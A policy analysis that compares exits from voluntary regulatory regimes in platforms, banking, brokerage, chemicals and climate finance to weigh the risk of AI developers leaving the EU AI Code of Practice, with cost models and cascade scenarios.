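The count is a useful indicator of what companies were willing to promise, but it gives every measure the same weight. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped their commitments on political advertising because they don't allow political adverts, so some of those losses may matter little. Democracy Reporting International disagrees because a ban also needs enforcing, and TikTok's had failed during elections in Romania. On the other hand, many of the measures that companies kept concern how the code runs and don't directly address disinformation.

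The count also doesn't measure how much the platforms did. In *Commitments unfulfilled* (2024), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, a body of fact-checking organisations, had already called for significant changes at most of them. A review by the European Digital Media Observatory reached a similar view of how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok performed in the first half of 2024, according to *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EDMO says* (Desmarais, 2025). The platforms had probably done little to carry out some of the commitments they dropped in 2025. Users lost little when those commitments ended, and the public record became more accurate.

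The coming audits probably explain much of the timing. LinkedIn cited auditing problems when it dropped several commitments to users, saying that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. Democracy Reporting International finds this argument weak because the code is more specific than the DSA and therefore easier to audit. That is true, but it may also give a company a reason to leave, because an auditor can catch a broken promise more easily when the promise is specific. In terms of the exit condition, the audits made staying riskier, so leaving added less enforcement risk.

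Politics may also have contributed. The new lists appeared two days after President Trump returned to office, and his administration opposed the EU's platform rules. But the audit explanation fits somewhat better, because Microsoft cut the most and Meta, which had turned against fact-checking most publicly, cut the least.

The Commission responded to Twitter's exit with a public warning. But it endorsed the code three weeks after publishing the four companies' shorter lists of commitments. It may have judged that fewer commitments with audits were better than more commitments without them, and that could well be right. Still, a company that saw both responses would conclude that it's safer to cut its commitments than to leave.

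### What carries over to AI

The AI Code makes this kind of retreat harder to see. A developer signs whole chapters, so researchers have no public list of the individual measures it signed up to and can't count the missing ones. A signatory that wanted to do less would have to change its own safety framework, interpret a commitment more loosely, or stop carrying out a measure. The AI Office can make up for this by using the framework and model report it already receives to record, for each new model, which of the Code's measures the developer carried out, replaced or dropped.

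The office could also use the comparison that showed LinkedIn's explanation was weak. If the hypothetical developer said that outside testing for cyber-attack risk was no longer necessary, the office would check how the developer's own framework rated that risk. Twitter submitted an incomplete report only a few months before it left, which is another reason to read signatories' documents closely. One case can't establish a pattern, but a sudden drop in the quality of a model report is a warning sign that takes little effort to follow up.

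The comparison is weaker on market exit and advertiser pressure. X had between 95 and 109 million monthly users in the EU in the reports the Commission cited, and it sells their attention to advertisers. If it left Europe, it would lose those users, and the service would become less useful to people elsewhere who follow them. An AI model works just as well for a customer in Texas if nobody in Europe can use it, so a developer with €8bn of European sales that left the market would mostly lose only those sales. Advertisers can also punish a platform without waiting for a regulator. The Commission had stopped paying for adverts on X about two years before it fined the company, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. Most AI developers depend more on subscriptions and business contracts, and those customers may never learn that a safety test didn't take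 place.

X's breaches were also fairly easy to observe. Anyone could see the checkmarks and try the search tool, and the researchers X turned away could complain. Manipulation on the platform is harder to measure, and the case about it has taken longer. Dangerous capabilities in an AI model are even harder for outsiders to detect. The AI Office's first fine may well be for something as visible as a missing training-data summary, even if a departing developer's weaker safety testing is the greater danger.

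## Compare the case with financial firms that could choose their supervisor

American banks and brokers have at times been able to lawfully change who supervised them, which neither X nor an AI developer in Europe has been able to do. Between 2004 and 2008, large investment banks could volunteer for group-wide supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and later withdraw. Until 1983, brokers could stay out of their industry's self-regulatory body and answer directly to the SEC. Ordinary banks can still change supervisor by changing their charter, although Congress has made this harder for banks in trouble.

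### The investment banks that volunteered

Before 2004, no US regulator supervised the largest investment banks as whole groups. The SEC regulated their brokerage subsidiaries, but no law gave it authority over the parent companies. In 2004 it created a voluntary scheme to cover them, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

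The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes how this worked. A bank asked the SEC to exempt its brokerage from the standard rule on capital, the cushion of money that absorbs losses. In return, the parent company accepted supervision of the whole group. It had to let the SEC examine its records, report regularly, and warn the SEC if its capital ratio was likely to fall below 10%. It also needed enough liquid funds to last a year without unsecured loans. The brokerage could then calculate its required capital with mathematical models, which usually gave a lower figure than the standard rule did.

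The banks had a second reason to join. An EU directive required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator at home supervised the whole group, or face significant restrictions on their European business. The programme was voluntary under American law, but a bank with a large London office had little choice but to join.

In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and JP Morgan bought it with support from the Federal Reserve (the Fed). In September Lehman went bankrupt, Merrill agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley got approval to become bank holding companies under the Fed. SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the CSE programme on 26 September. He concluded in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had "diminished the perceived mandate"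 of the programme and made it less effective.

### Whether the power to withdraw was to blame

No bank ever used its power to leave the programme. All the original members were still in it when Bear Stearns collapsed, including Citigroup and JP Morgan, whose main supervisor was the Fed. A bank that left would have saved some reporting costs but lost its favourable capital treatment and put its European business at risk, so a threat to leave would not have been very believable.

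Cox could still be right if SEC staff held back because they feared a bank might leave the programme. But the SEC division that ran the programme denied feeling constrained, and told the Inspector General that it had always believed it could make a member raise capital or shrink its balance sheet. Both sides had a motive for their accounts, since Cox was blaming Congress for never giving the SEC the authority and the division was defending its own record. If the division's account is true, its failure to act is harder to excuse.

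According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its mortgage risk managers were short of people and expertise, but they didn't make it cut back. The SEC had admitted four of the five banks before it finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' internal auditors check risk controls that its own rule reserved for outside auditors. About 13 people monitored the five banks and another seven inspected them, or roughly four people per bank.

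A second audit by the Inspector General, published the same day, complicates Cox's argument because supervision was also poor under the compulsory scheme it examined. That scheme required 146 brokers belonging to larger groups to send the SEC information about risks elsewhere in the group. Nearly a third of the firms required to file hadn't done so, and the SEC hadn't enforced the requirement. Its staff reviewed only six firms' filings in depth.

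The rules also did not account for the danger. Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements but still collapsed. The liquidity requirement was based on the assumption that lenders would keep lending against good collateral, but in March 2008 they stopped. SEC staff compared their work to building a ten-foot levee where international standards called for eight feet, then facing a fifteen-foot surge. They pointed out that IndyMac, a savings bank, had also failed and that the government had rescued the insurer AIG, though supervision of both was compulsory.

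Some critics blamed the programme for removing a limit on borrowing of about 12 times capital. SEC staff replied that large brokers had long used another method of calculating capital that had no such limit. The Inspector General's summary of the old rule also lists two methods, only one of which capped debt. The fairer criticism is that the SEC could have imposed a cap but never did.

Weak supervision therefore explains more of the programme's failure than the firms' power to withdraw does. Better supervision might not have saved Bear Stearns, and the Inspector General expressly avoided saying what caused its collapse.

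Congress nevertheless limited some firms' ability to leave Fed supervision through Section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Lawyers call this section the Hotel California provision, and it applies to large bank holding companies that took government capital during the crisis, including Goldman and Morgan Stanley. If one of them gives up its bank, the Fed keeps supervising it unless a council of regulators agrees to release it.

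### Banks that changed their charter

A US bank picks its main supervisor when it picks its charter, the legal authorisation to operate as a bank. According to Banking Dive, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. State-chartered banks are supervised by their state and by either the Fed, if they belong to the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), if they don't. Until 2011, a separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised savings banks.

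In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, turned its national bank into a savings bank. As a result, the Office of Thrift Supervision replaced the OCC as the bank's supervisor and the Fed as its parent company's. Countrywide's managers expected the new supervisor to be less intrusive, according to a Fed memo later published by the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

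Countrywide's switch of supervisors can't have caused most of the losses, although it looks terrible in hindsight. The company had already made many of its worst loans by early 2007, under its previous supervisors. The case is therefore better evidence of what a bank may want from a switch than of its effects.

A supervisor that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient with its largest banks. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, explains that the OCC, the FDIC and the states charged banks for examinations, so a supervisor that lost a bank also lost income. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When the bank's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed in the 1970s, called the danger of such leniency a "competition for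 laxity".

Dodd-Frank abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and divided its work among the OCC, the Fed and the FDIC. As the Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* points out, the number of agencies didn't fall, because the act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Section 612 of the act generally stops a bank from switching between national and state charters while it is under a formal enforcement order. The bank can still switch if its new supervisor has a plan to deal with the problem and the old one doesn't object. Banks in good standing can change charters freely.

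### How much harm switching did

Banks have many innocent reasons to switch supervisors. Two merging banks with different supervisors have to choose one. Chase switched its Delaware bank's supervisor in 1990 so it could sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank switched in 2004 to expand nationwide more easily. Rosen counted 2,298 switches among the three federal supervisors between 1977 and 2003, and about a third followed a merger.

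Rosen tested whether switching supervisors was harmful by comparing banks before and after they switched. If supervisors were competing by being lax, banks that switched should have failed more often without earning much more to make up for it. If supervisors were competing usefully, for instance by specialising in different kinds of bank, profits should have risen without extra failures. The table gives the main results. The first two rows show the change from one year before a switch to five years after it, relative to similar banks that never switched.

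| | Switches in 1977–91 | Switches from 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | No significant change | Up 0.21 percentage points |
| Equity as a share of assets | Down 0.32 points | Down 0.63 points |
| Predicted failure rate over five years, had the bank not changed its ways | 2.99% | 0.30% |
| Actual failure rate over five years | 2.46% | 0.17% |

Rosen concluded that competition among supervisors was useful, at least after 1991. The rise in profits was large, about a fifth of the average return. The evidence on failures is much weaker than it looks, because a failure rate of 0.17% across about 1,000 switches between 1992 and 2001 means only one or two banks failed. Those were also good years for banking, when few banks of any kind failed, and the banks that switched were running down their equity. The study ends before the crisis that would have tested them, and it leaves out the Office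 of Thrift Supervision.

An earlier paper, Rosen's *Is three a crowd* (2002), also found some benefit in letting banks leave an examiner. Rosen considered the idea that some examiners want a "quiet life" and resist any change that would make a bank harder to assess, and the results suggested that some banks switched to escape such examiners. A bank's departure from a cautious supervisor therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether the examiner was good or lazy.

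Comparisons like Rosen's have a built-in weakness, because banks that choose to switch may differ from those that stay in ways the accounts don't show. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining, on a timetable fixed in advance by law. Because the banks didn't choose who would examine them next, the paper could compare the ratings that two supervisors gave the same bank under the same rules.

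Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, according to the published 2014 version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State supervisors then partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The Fed made 76% of the downgrades at the state banks it helped to supervise, and the FDIC made 65% at the state banks under it. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state supervisor was more lenient relative to its federal counterpart.

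State supervisors disputed the work. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on a working paper, and some state officials objected that two of the four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks. Those affiliations are relevant to a finding that federal supervisors are stricter, but they don't explain why the difference appears within the same banks.

The study shows that one supervisor can apply identical rules more leniently than another, which makes a choice of supervisor valuable. It gives less support to the theory about fees. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of later jobs there.

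The fixed rotation also limits how much a bank gains by choosing a lenient state supervisor, since a federal examiner follows the state one. The Stanford research institute SIEPR estimates that nearly 70% of US commercial banks have this dual supervision. Silicon Valley Bank was one of them, and when it failed in 2023 its supervisors blamed each other for acting too late.

### Brokers and compulsory membership

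Brokers faced a different choice, between an industry body and the government. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2015) gives the history. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would write and enforce rules for trading outside the stock exchanges. Only one general association ever registered, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which was succeeded in 2007 by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Membership was optional, and from 1965 the SEC directly supervised brokers that did not join and set its own examinations for their staff. These brokers were in much the same position as an AI developer outside the Code.

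The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 98-38* (1983) required brokers to join the association, ending the option of direct supervision by the SEC. It was signed on 6 June and took effect six months later. According to the SEC, the House committee preferred self-regulation to direct regulation, partly because the association had a wider and more effective range of penalties than the SEC did. In 1938 a Senate committee had warned that if the SEC policed every broker itself, it would need many more branch offices and a great deal of public money.

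Congress closed the route mainly because the SEC was duplicating a job that another body could do with better tools, not because brokers outside the association had caused a disaster.

The law now ties the right to trade to membership. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a broker's registration with the SEC takes effect only once the firm has joined an association, or an exchange if it trades solely there. A firm that resigns from FINRA must give up almost all its business, and can continue trading only on exchanges to which it belongs. FINRA can still bring a complaint over the firm's past conduct within two years of its resignation. By contrast, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate pact, could leave and carry on banking.

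Expulsion has the same effect, without the firm's consent. An expelled firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, but it may be out of business before either decides. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to close a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. A private body has to follow much stricter procedures when firms need its membership to stay in business.

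Even when membership was compulsory, some firms could avoid it. The SEC had exempted exchange members that had no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. In 1976 it decided not to count profits from trading with a firm's own money through another broker toward that limit. It intended this for people on the exchange floor who occasionally hedged a position. High-speed trading firms later used the same exemption to trade very large amounts without joining FINRA. Their share of orders sent directly to private trading venues rose from 32% in 2012 to 48% in 2014.

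The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) reports that 64 registered brokers were outside FINRA as of April 2023. They traded about $405bn of listed shares off the exchanges that month, and one firm accounted for more than half of it. The exemption from FINRA membership had been written for a few minor traders. The SEC proposed narrowing it in 2015, adopted a revised version in 2023 and gave firms until September 2024 to comply, more than nine years after the first proposal.

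### What carries over to frontier AI

Compulsory membership works for brokers because they need permission to do business. Frontier AI developers need no general licence, and the AI Act lets a provider put a model on the market without prior approval. If leaving the Code also meant losing the right to sell in the EU, the invented developer would have no reason to consider leaving, because it would give up €8bn in sales to save €20m. Compulsory membership for AI would need a new law and probably an appeals process.

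Congress's 1983 reasons apply only partly to AI. Supervising firms one by one does take public staff, and the AI Office has too few. But the brokers' association had stronger penalties than the SEC, whereas the Code has no enforcement body of its own, so pushing developers to join it would not give them a better enforcer.

A developer in the EU can't switch supervisors as Countrywide did, because the AI Office supervises it whether or not it signs. In the United States, the California and New York laws apply side by side, so a developer can't escape one by registering under the other. It could try to move abroad, as UBS reportedly considered in its dispute over Swiss capital rules, but moving abroad is a much bigger step than changing a charter.

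The problem of fees could also arise with auditors. Under the White House accord, each company hires the outside auditor that checks its safety controls, and presumably can replace one it finds too strict. Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, may allow an industry-run body, which would face the same pressure if its members paid for it. If ten members paid equal fees, the body would lose a tenth of its income whenever one left, five times the share that the OCC lost when Chase left.

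The Dodd-Frank limit on troubled banks suggests how the AI Office could already respond when a signatory withdraws while questions are open. It can't stop the withdrawal, but it can keep pursuing the questions. Suppose the AI Office had been asking the invented developer about weak security around Model B when the developer left on 1 December. It should immediately put the unanswered questions into a formal request and ask how the developer plans to fix the problem without the Code. It should also examine a departure during an inquiry more closely than one when no inquiry is open.

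Bear Stearns shows that staying in a supervisory programme doesn't make a firm safe. It was a member in good standing and met the programme's main numerical tests, even as its supervisors recorded a series of concerns. A signatory could likewise complete every evaluation in the Code and still have a model that is dangerous in a way the evaluations don't measure. The AI Office has a legal advantage over the SEC because it can still enforce Article 55 against a signatory that has kept to the Code. But its safety unit has barely more than one person for each company that received its first requests, while the SEC had about four for each investment bank.

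## Estimate the reputational cost and the risk that others follow

Leaving the Code would save the invented developer €20m a year but add about €15m in expected fines, so it will stay only if it expects the damage to its reputation to cost more than €5m a year. If half of every euro of lost sales would have been profit, the damage would have to reduce sales by more than €10m, or 0.125% of its EU revenue.

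A few cancelled contracts could cost that much, but the figure depends heavily on the expected fine. If managers expected a fine the size of X's, the developer would leave unless it expected to lose more than €28m of sales. Leaving might also win business from American buyers who dislike European rules. If that business were worth €20m a year and expected fines were the original €15m, the developer would have to lose more than €30m of EU sales before leaving cost it more than staying.

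### Who could punish an exit

Five groups could cost the developer money if it leaves the regime. The last column of the table shows what each group would have to do to cost it €5m a year, assuming it has borrowed €10bn and spends €1m to replace a senior researcher.

| Group | What it can observe | What it could do | What would cost €5m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The list of signatories and any published safety reports | Switch supplier or demand better terms | €10m of lost sales |
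| Public buyers | The same, plus whatever their tenders ask for | Give the developer's bids lower marks | €10m of lost sales |
| Insurers | The developer's answers to their questions | Raise premiums or narrow the cover | Premiums €5m higher |
| Investors and lenders | Company filings and the press | Demand a higher return | Interest 0.05 percentage points higher |
| Staff | What the developer actually does | Resign, turn down job offers or report breaches | Five senior researchers leaving each year |

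Everyone except the developer's own staff relies mainly on what the developer or the European Commission discloses. The Commission's list shows only current signatories, not when they signed or which companies have left. A buyer who checks it once can't tell a company that left from one that never signed. If a signatory quietly stops keeping its commitments, its staff may be the only people outside management who notice.

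It is harder to establish how strongly any of these groups would react. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* (July 2025) quotes Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who expected the new rules to affect how businesses that use generative AI check their suppliers. But the forecast concerned the AI Act's duties, not signing the Code.

A regulator can look for better evidence in tender documents, supplier questionnaires, insurers' application forms and the risk sections of prospectuses. The wording matters, because a developer that leaves could lose a contract if a bank asks its suppliers whether they have signed the Code, but can still answer yes if the bank asks only whether they comply with the AI Act. A public buyer in the EU that asked for a signature would probably have to accept equivalent proof, which would weaken the penalty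 for leaving.

Meta's refusal is a poor test of the reputational cost. In July 2025 Meta earned nearly all its money from advertising and gave away the weights of its Llama models, so few customers had an AI contract to cancel. The relevant loss is also too small to detect from outside. The invented developer would stay to avoid losing 0.125% of its EU revenue, and a large technology company's sales vary by far more than that for unrelated reasons. An analyst who found no change in Meta's sales or share price after the refusal couldn't rule out a loss of that size. Managers and regulators can therefore debate which side of the €5m threshold a real developer would fall on, but they can't settle it from Meta's experience.

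### What membership proved in the chemical industry

Customers have good reason to punish a company for leaving only if membership indicates how companies behave. In the chemical industry, membership indicated rather little, at least about pollution.

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One board member described the association's approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

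In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

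Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. A scheme that can't screen its members attracts those with the most to hide, which economists call adverse selection. Large and well-known firms also joined more often, presumably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members didn't clean up any faster than other firms. They improved more slowly in King and Lenox's simpler comparison, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for fixed differences between firms.

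Firms outside Responsible Care started to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, staying out did hurt those firms' reputations, and they responded by polluting less. A developer that left the Code might similarly become more careful because more people were watching it.

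Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe the study's weaknesses in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. The more careful comparison depended on the few plants that joined or left during the period. It also used production data that were unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to separate the effect of joining from the effect of what kind of firm joins, by looking at each firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join without directly changing emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution on average for a given size of plant. In some tests, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to similar non-member plants.

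The main evidence in the programme's favour is a reduction in accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Membership may have helped more with accidents than with routine emissions because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. The same could be true of AI, because a developer has stronger reasons of its own to protect its model weights from theft than to look for harms that would fall on strangers.

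It is unclear whether outside checks make membership more informative. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King looks back on this research and notes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents when Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. They studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

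### When business partners enforce a code

Trade associations can also make membership meaningful by expelling firms, but they dislike losing fees. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the association behind Responsible Care said it had expelled no one, although some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The association of chemical distributors was stricter. It ended three memberships in 1995 because the firms refused an outside check of their environmental policies, and nine more after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998.

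The distributors were strict because their business partners demanded it. Under Responsible Care, chemical manufacturers were supposed to check how distributors handled their products, so each manufacturer audited its distributors separately. The distributors preferred a single common audit. Some manufacturers had already stopped using distributors that fell short. In 1999 Ford and General Motors similarly announced that their main suppliers would have to be certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known businesses enforce them on their trading partners.

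For AI, this suggests that business customers could matter more than public opinion. A bank whose contract required independent evaluations could threaten to cancel as soon as the developer stopped them, long before the AI Office could impose a fine. But a bank that cared mainly about price and speed might never ask for evaluations.

### AI companies' earlier promises

AI companies have an uneven record on voluntary commitments too. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House on subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024.

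The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score may reflect secrecy more than inaction, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some commitments also suited some companies poorly, such as those that mostly don't develop models. The scores show that a customer relying on public documents couldn't confirm that the companies had kept their promises, but they don't show that half the promises were broken.

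Meta was among the six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, and it refused to sign the EU Code the following year. A customer who took the refusal as a sign that Meta was generally secretive would have misjudged the company.

If customers know how little such memberships have proved, they will presumably value a signature less and punish an exit less. The Code deserves somewhat more trust than Responsible Care did, because its signatories send their model reports to a regulator that can enforce the underlying duties. Leaving could also reveal more about a company than never joining, although King and Lenox found little evidence that the chemical firms that left Responsible Care differed from those that stayed.

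### How one exit could lead to others

The reputational cost of leaving also depends on who else has left, because a developer attracts less criticism when it is one of several outside the Code. Suppose the invented developer expects to lose €2m a year for each large competitor still in the Code. If three remain, leaving would cost it €6m a year, more than the €5m needed to keep it in. If only two remain, the cost would fall to €4m and it would leave, so its threshold is three remaining competitors.

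Suppose a code has five large members, each numbered by how many other members it needs in order to stay. Firm 4 stays only while at least four others do, Firm 3 needs three others, and so on down to Firm 0, which would stay even alone. While all five are members, each has the number it needs, so none wants to leave.

Suppose a new chief executive takes Firm 0 out of the code for personal reasons. Firm 4 then leaves because only three other members remain. Firm 3 leaves next because it has only two others, and Firm 2 follows because it has only one. Firm 1 won't stay alone, so the code ends up with no members. The outcome is very different if another firm leaves first.

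| First to leave | Who follows | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 4 | Nobody | 4 |
| Firm 3 | Firm 4 | 3 |
| Firm 2 | Firms 4 and 3 | 2 |
| Firm 1 | Firms 4, 3 and 2 | 1 |
| Firm 0 | Everyone | 0 |

The departure of the most committed firm does the most damage, while the least committed firm can leave without affecting the others because they were prepared to manage without it. A regulator may therefore be making a mistake if it spends all its effort on keeping its most reluctant signatory.

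Small differences between firms can also change the outcome. If Firm 3 were willing to stay with only two other members, Firm 0's exit would drive out only Firm 4, and three members would remain. Nobody could tell the two groups apart before Firm 0 left, because all five firms are members in both cases. The AI Office could ask signatories what they would do if a competitor left, but a company that wanted a lighter Code would have a reason to exaggerate its willingness to follow.

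The AI Office's staff shortage could speed up a cascade of exits. Suppose one earlier exit stretched the Office enough to cut the invented developer's added enforcement cost from €15m to €13m. The developer would then stay only if it expected more than €7m of reputational damage from leaving. Its three remaining competitors would account for only €6m, so it would leave. Its threshold for staying would have risen from three remaining competitors to four, even though its opinion of the Code hadn't changed.

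### Why a cascade might stop

The model leaves out some reasons firms stay when others leave. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* acknowledges that free riding can make firms leave and eventually destroy a programme, but sets out to explain why many programmes survive it. One explanation is that each remaining member matters more as membership shrinks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms keep a programme going while others free ride. These firms expect to suffer most from the stricter regulation that would follow a collapse.

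That reasoning could apply to the Code. If the Code collapsed, the Commission might write common specifications itself, and developers would have less influence over those. A company that expected this would have more reason to stay as others left, whereas the threshold model assumes it would have less.

Members may also value protection from one another's mistakes. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King's study of accidents in the American chemical industry, cites research finding that one company's drug recall lowered the combined share value of 50 rivals by 1%. Barnett and King found that the harm one firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major crisis and shrank after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This protection could keep a company in a code even if its customers never ask about membership. But a careful company could leave if a less careful member's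 accident discredited the code itself.

### The collapse of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance look like a real cascade. Banks formed the alliance in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative and pledged to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

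Members began to leave the climate banking alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The departures started in the United States and spread to Canada and beyond (ESG Dive, 2025). The alliance also lost major British members, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

On 27 August 2025, the alliance's steering group asked the remaining banks to vote on ending membership altogether (UNEP FI, 2025). The banks agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance on setting climate targets remains available to any bank.

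One prominent departure was enough to halt the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for investment firms. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities shortly afterwards. The threshold model gives every firm's departure equal weight, but the departure of a firm as large as BlackRock can clearly carry more.

Banks that leave one after another may, however, all be responding to the same pressure rather than following each other. American politicians had turned against climate commitments, and a bank that feared losing business or favour in Washington had a reason to leave whatever its competitors did. Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some lawmakers also alleged that membership breached antitrust law. Staying therefore carried a legal risk, and avoiding it would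 count as a saving from leaving in the exit condition.

The order of departures doesn't show whether large Canadian and British banks left because American banks had gone or because their extensive business in the United States meant they faced the same politicians. Both causes could have worked together, because each departure left the remaining members more exposed to attack. Politics probably started the departures, and the early ones probably made the later ones easier. A series of exits by banks with almost no American business would be better evidence of a cascade.

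The Code is sturdier than the alliance in two respects. A developer that leaves the Code must still comply with the AI Act, whereas banks that left the alliance had no equivalent legal duty to keep setting climate targets. The antitrust charge would also be harder to bring against the Code, because a public authority published it to help companies obey a statute.

The political risk is more worrying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all American, and the US government has already backed X's appeal against a European fine. If it pressed all five to leave the Code, they could all leave at the same time, even if none of them cared what the others did. Having many committed members makes it less likely that one departure will lead to others, but it protects a code much less against pressure on most members at once.

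### The Code after Meta's refusal

Meta's refusal to sign the Code in July 2025 didn't lead to many others. Google and OpenAI had both agreed to the Code by the end of that month, according to ITPro, and every large developer that signed was still listed as a signatory in September 2026.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about an exit. Some companies may have decided before Meta announced its position. Meta had also never been a member, so nobody had joined on the assumption that it would stay. Its refusal resembles the departure of Firm 4, which the rest can do without. If Anthropic or Google withdrew, the others would lose a company that had tried the Code for over a year and seemed committed to it.

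A newer pledge suggests that developers consider each scheme separately. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ten AI companies signed a French declaration on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Seven of the ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, were also on the Code's September list. Google had signed the Code but did not sign the declaration. Meta signed neither, although it had joined the White House accord six weeks earlier.

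## Test a threat to leave the market

A developer that leaves the Code can keep selling in Europe. Some companies go further and threaten to withdraw a product from a market unless the government changes the rules. Such a threat is easy to make, so the government has to work out whether the company would lose more by carrying it out than by complying.

### A procedure for judging credibility

A company gains by withdrawing from a market when

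> compliance cost avoided + value of deterring other governments > profit lost + cost of getting out

The deterrence term matters because a company that leaves one country may persuade others to drop similar plans. A regulator can estimate the terms, and check the result, in six steps:

1. Estimate the profit the company would lose each year. Deduct only costs that would disappear along with the customers, such as the computing power that serves them. The cost of training the model stays the same.
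2. Estimate the compliance cost it would avoid, including expected fines.
3. Add a value for deterrence, but only if other governments are seriously considering the same rule.
4. Read the contracts. A company that means to leave stops renewing them and gives its customers notice.
5. Find out which rivals could take the customers. Ready rivals make leaving worse for the company and easier for the country to bear.
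6. Check whether the law would still reach the company after it left.

For the invented developer, the first two steps are almost enough to test the threat. It has €8bn of EU sales, so at a 50% margin it would lose €4bn of profit a year by leaving. It would save at most €60m in the cost of following the Code and about €6m in expected fines (a 2% yearly chance of paying €300m). Leaving would therefore cost about 60 times what it saved. Paying the maximum fine of €1.2bn every year would still cost less than leaving.

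Leaving the EU would still lose the developer money even if it deterred other governments from copying the EU's rules. Suppose 20 governments were about to copy them, and each would add only €20m a year to the developer's costs because the developer could reuse most of its European testing. If leaving stopped all 20, the developer would gain another €400m a year, but its total gain would still be less than an eighth of its loss.

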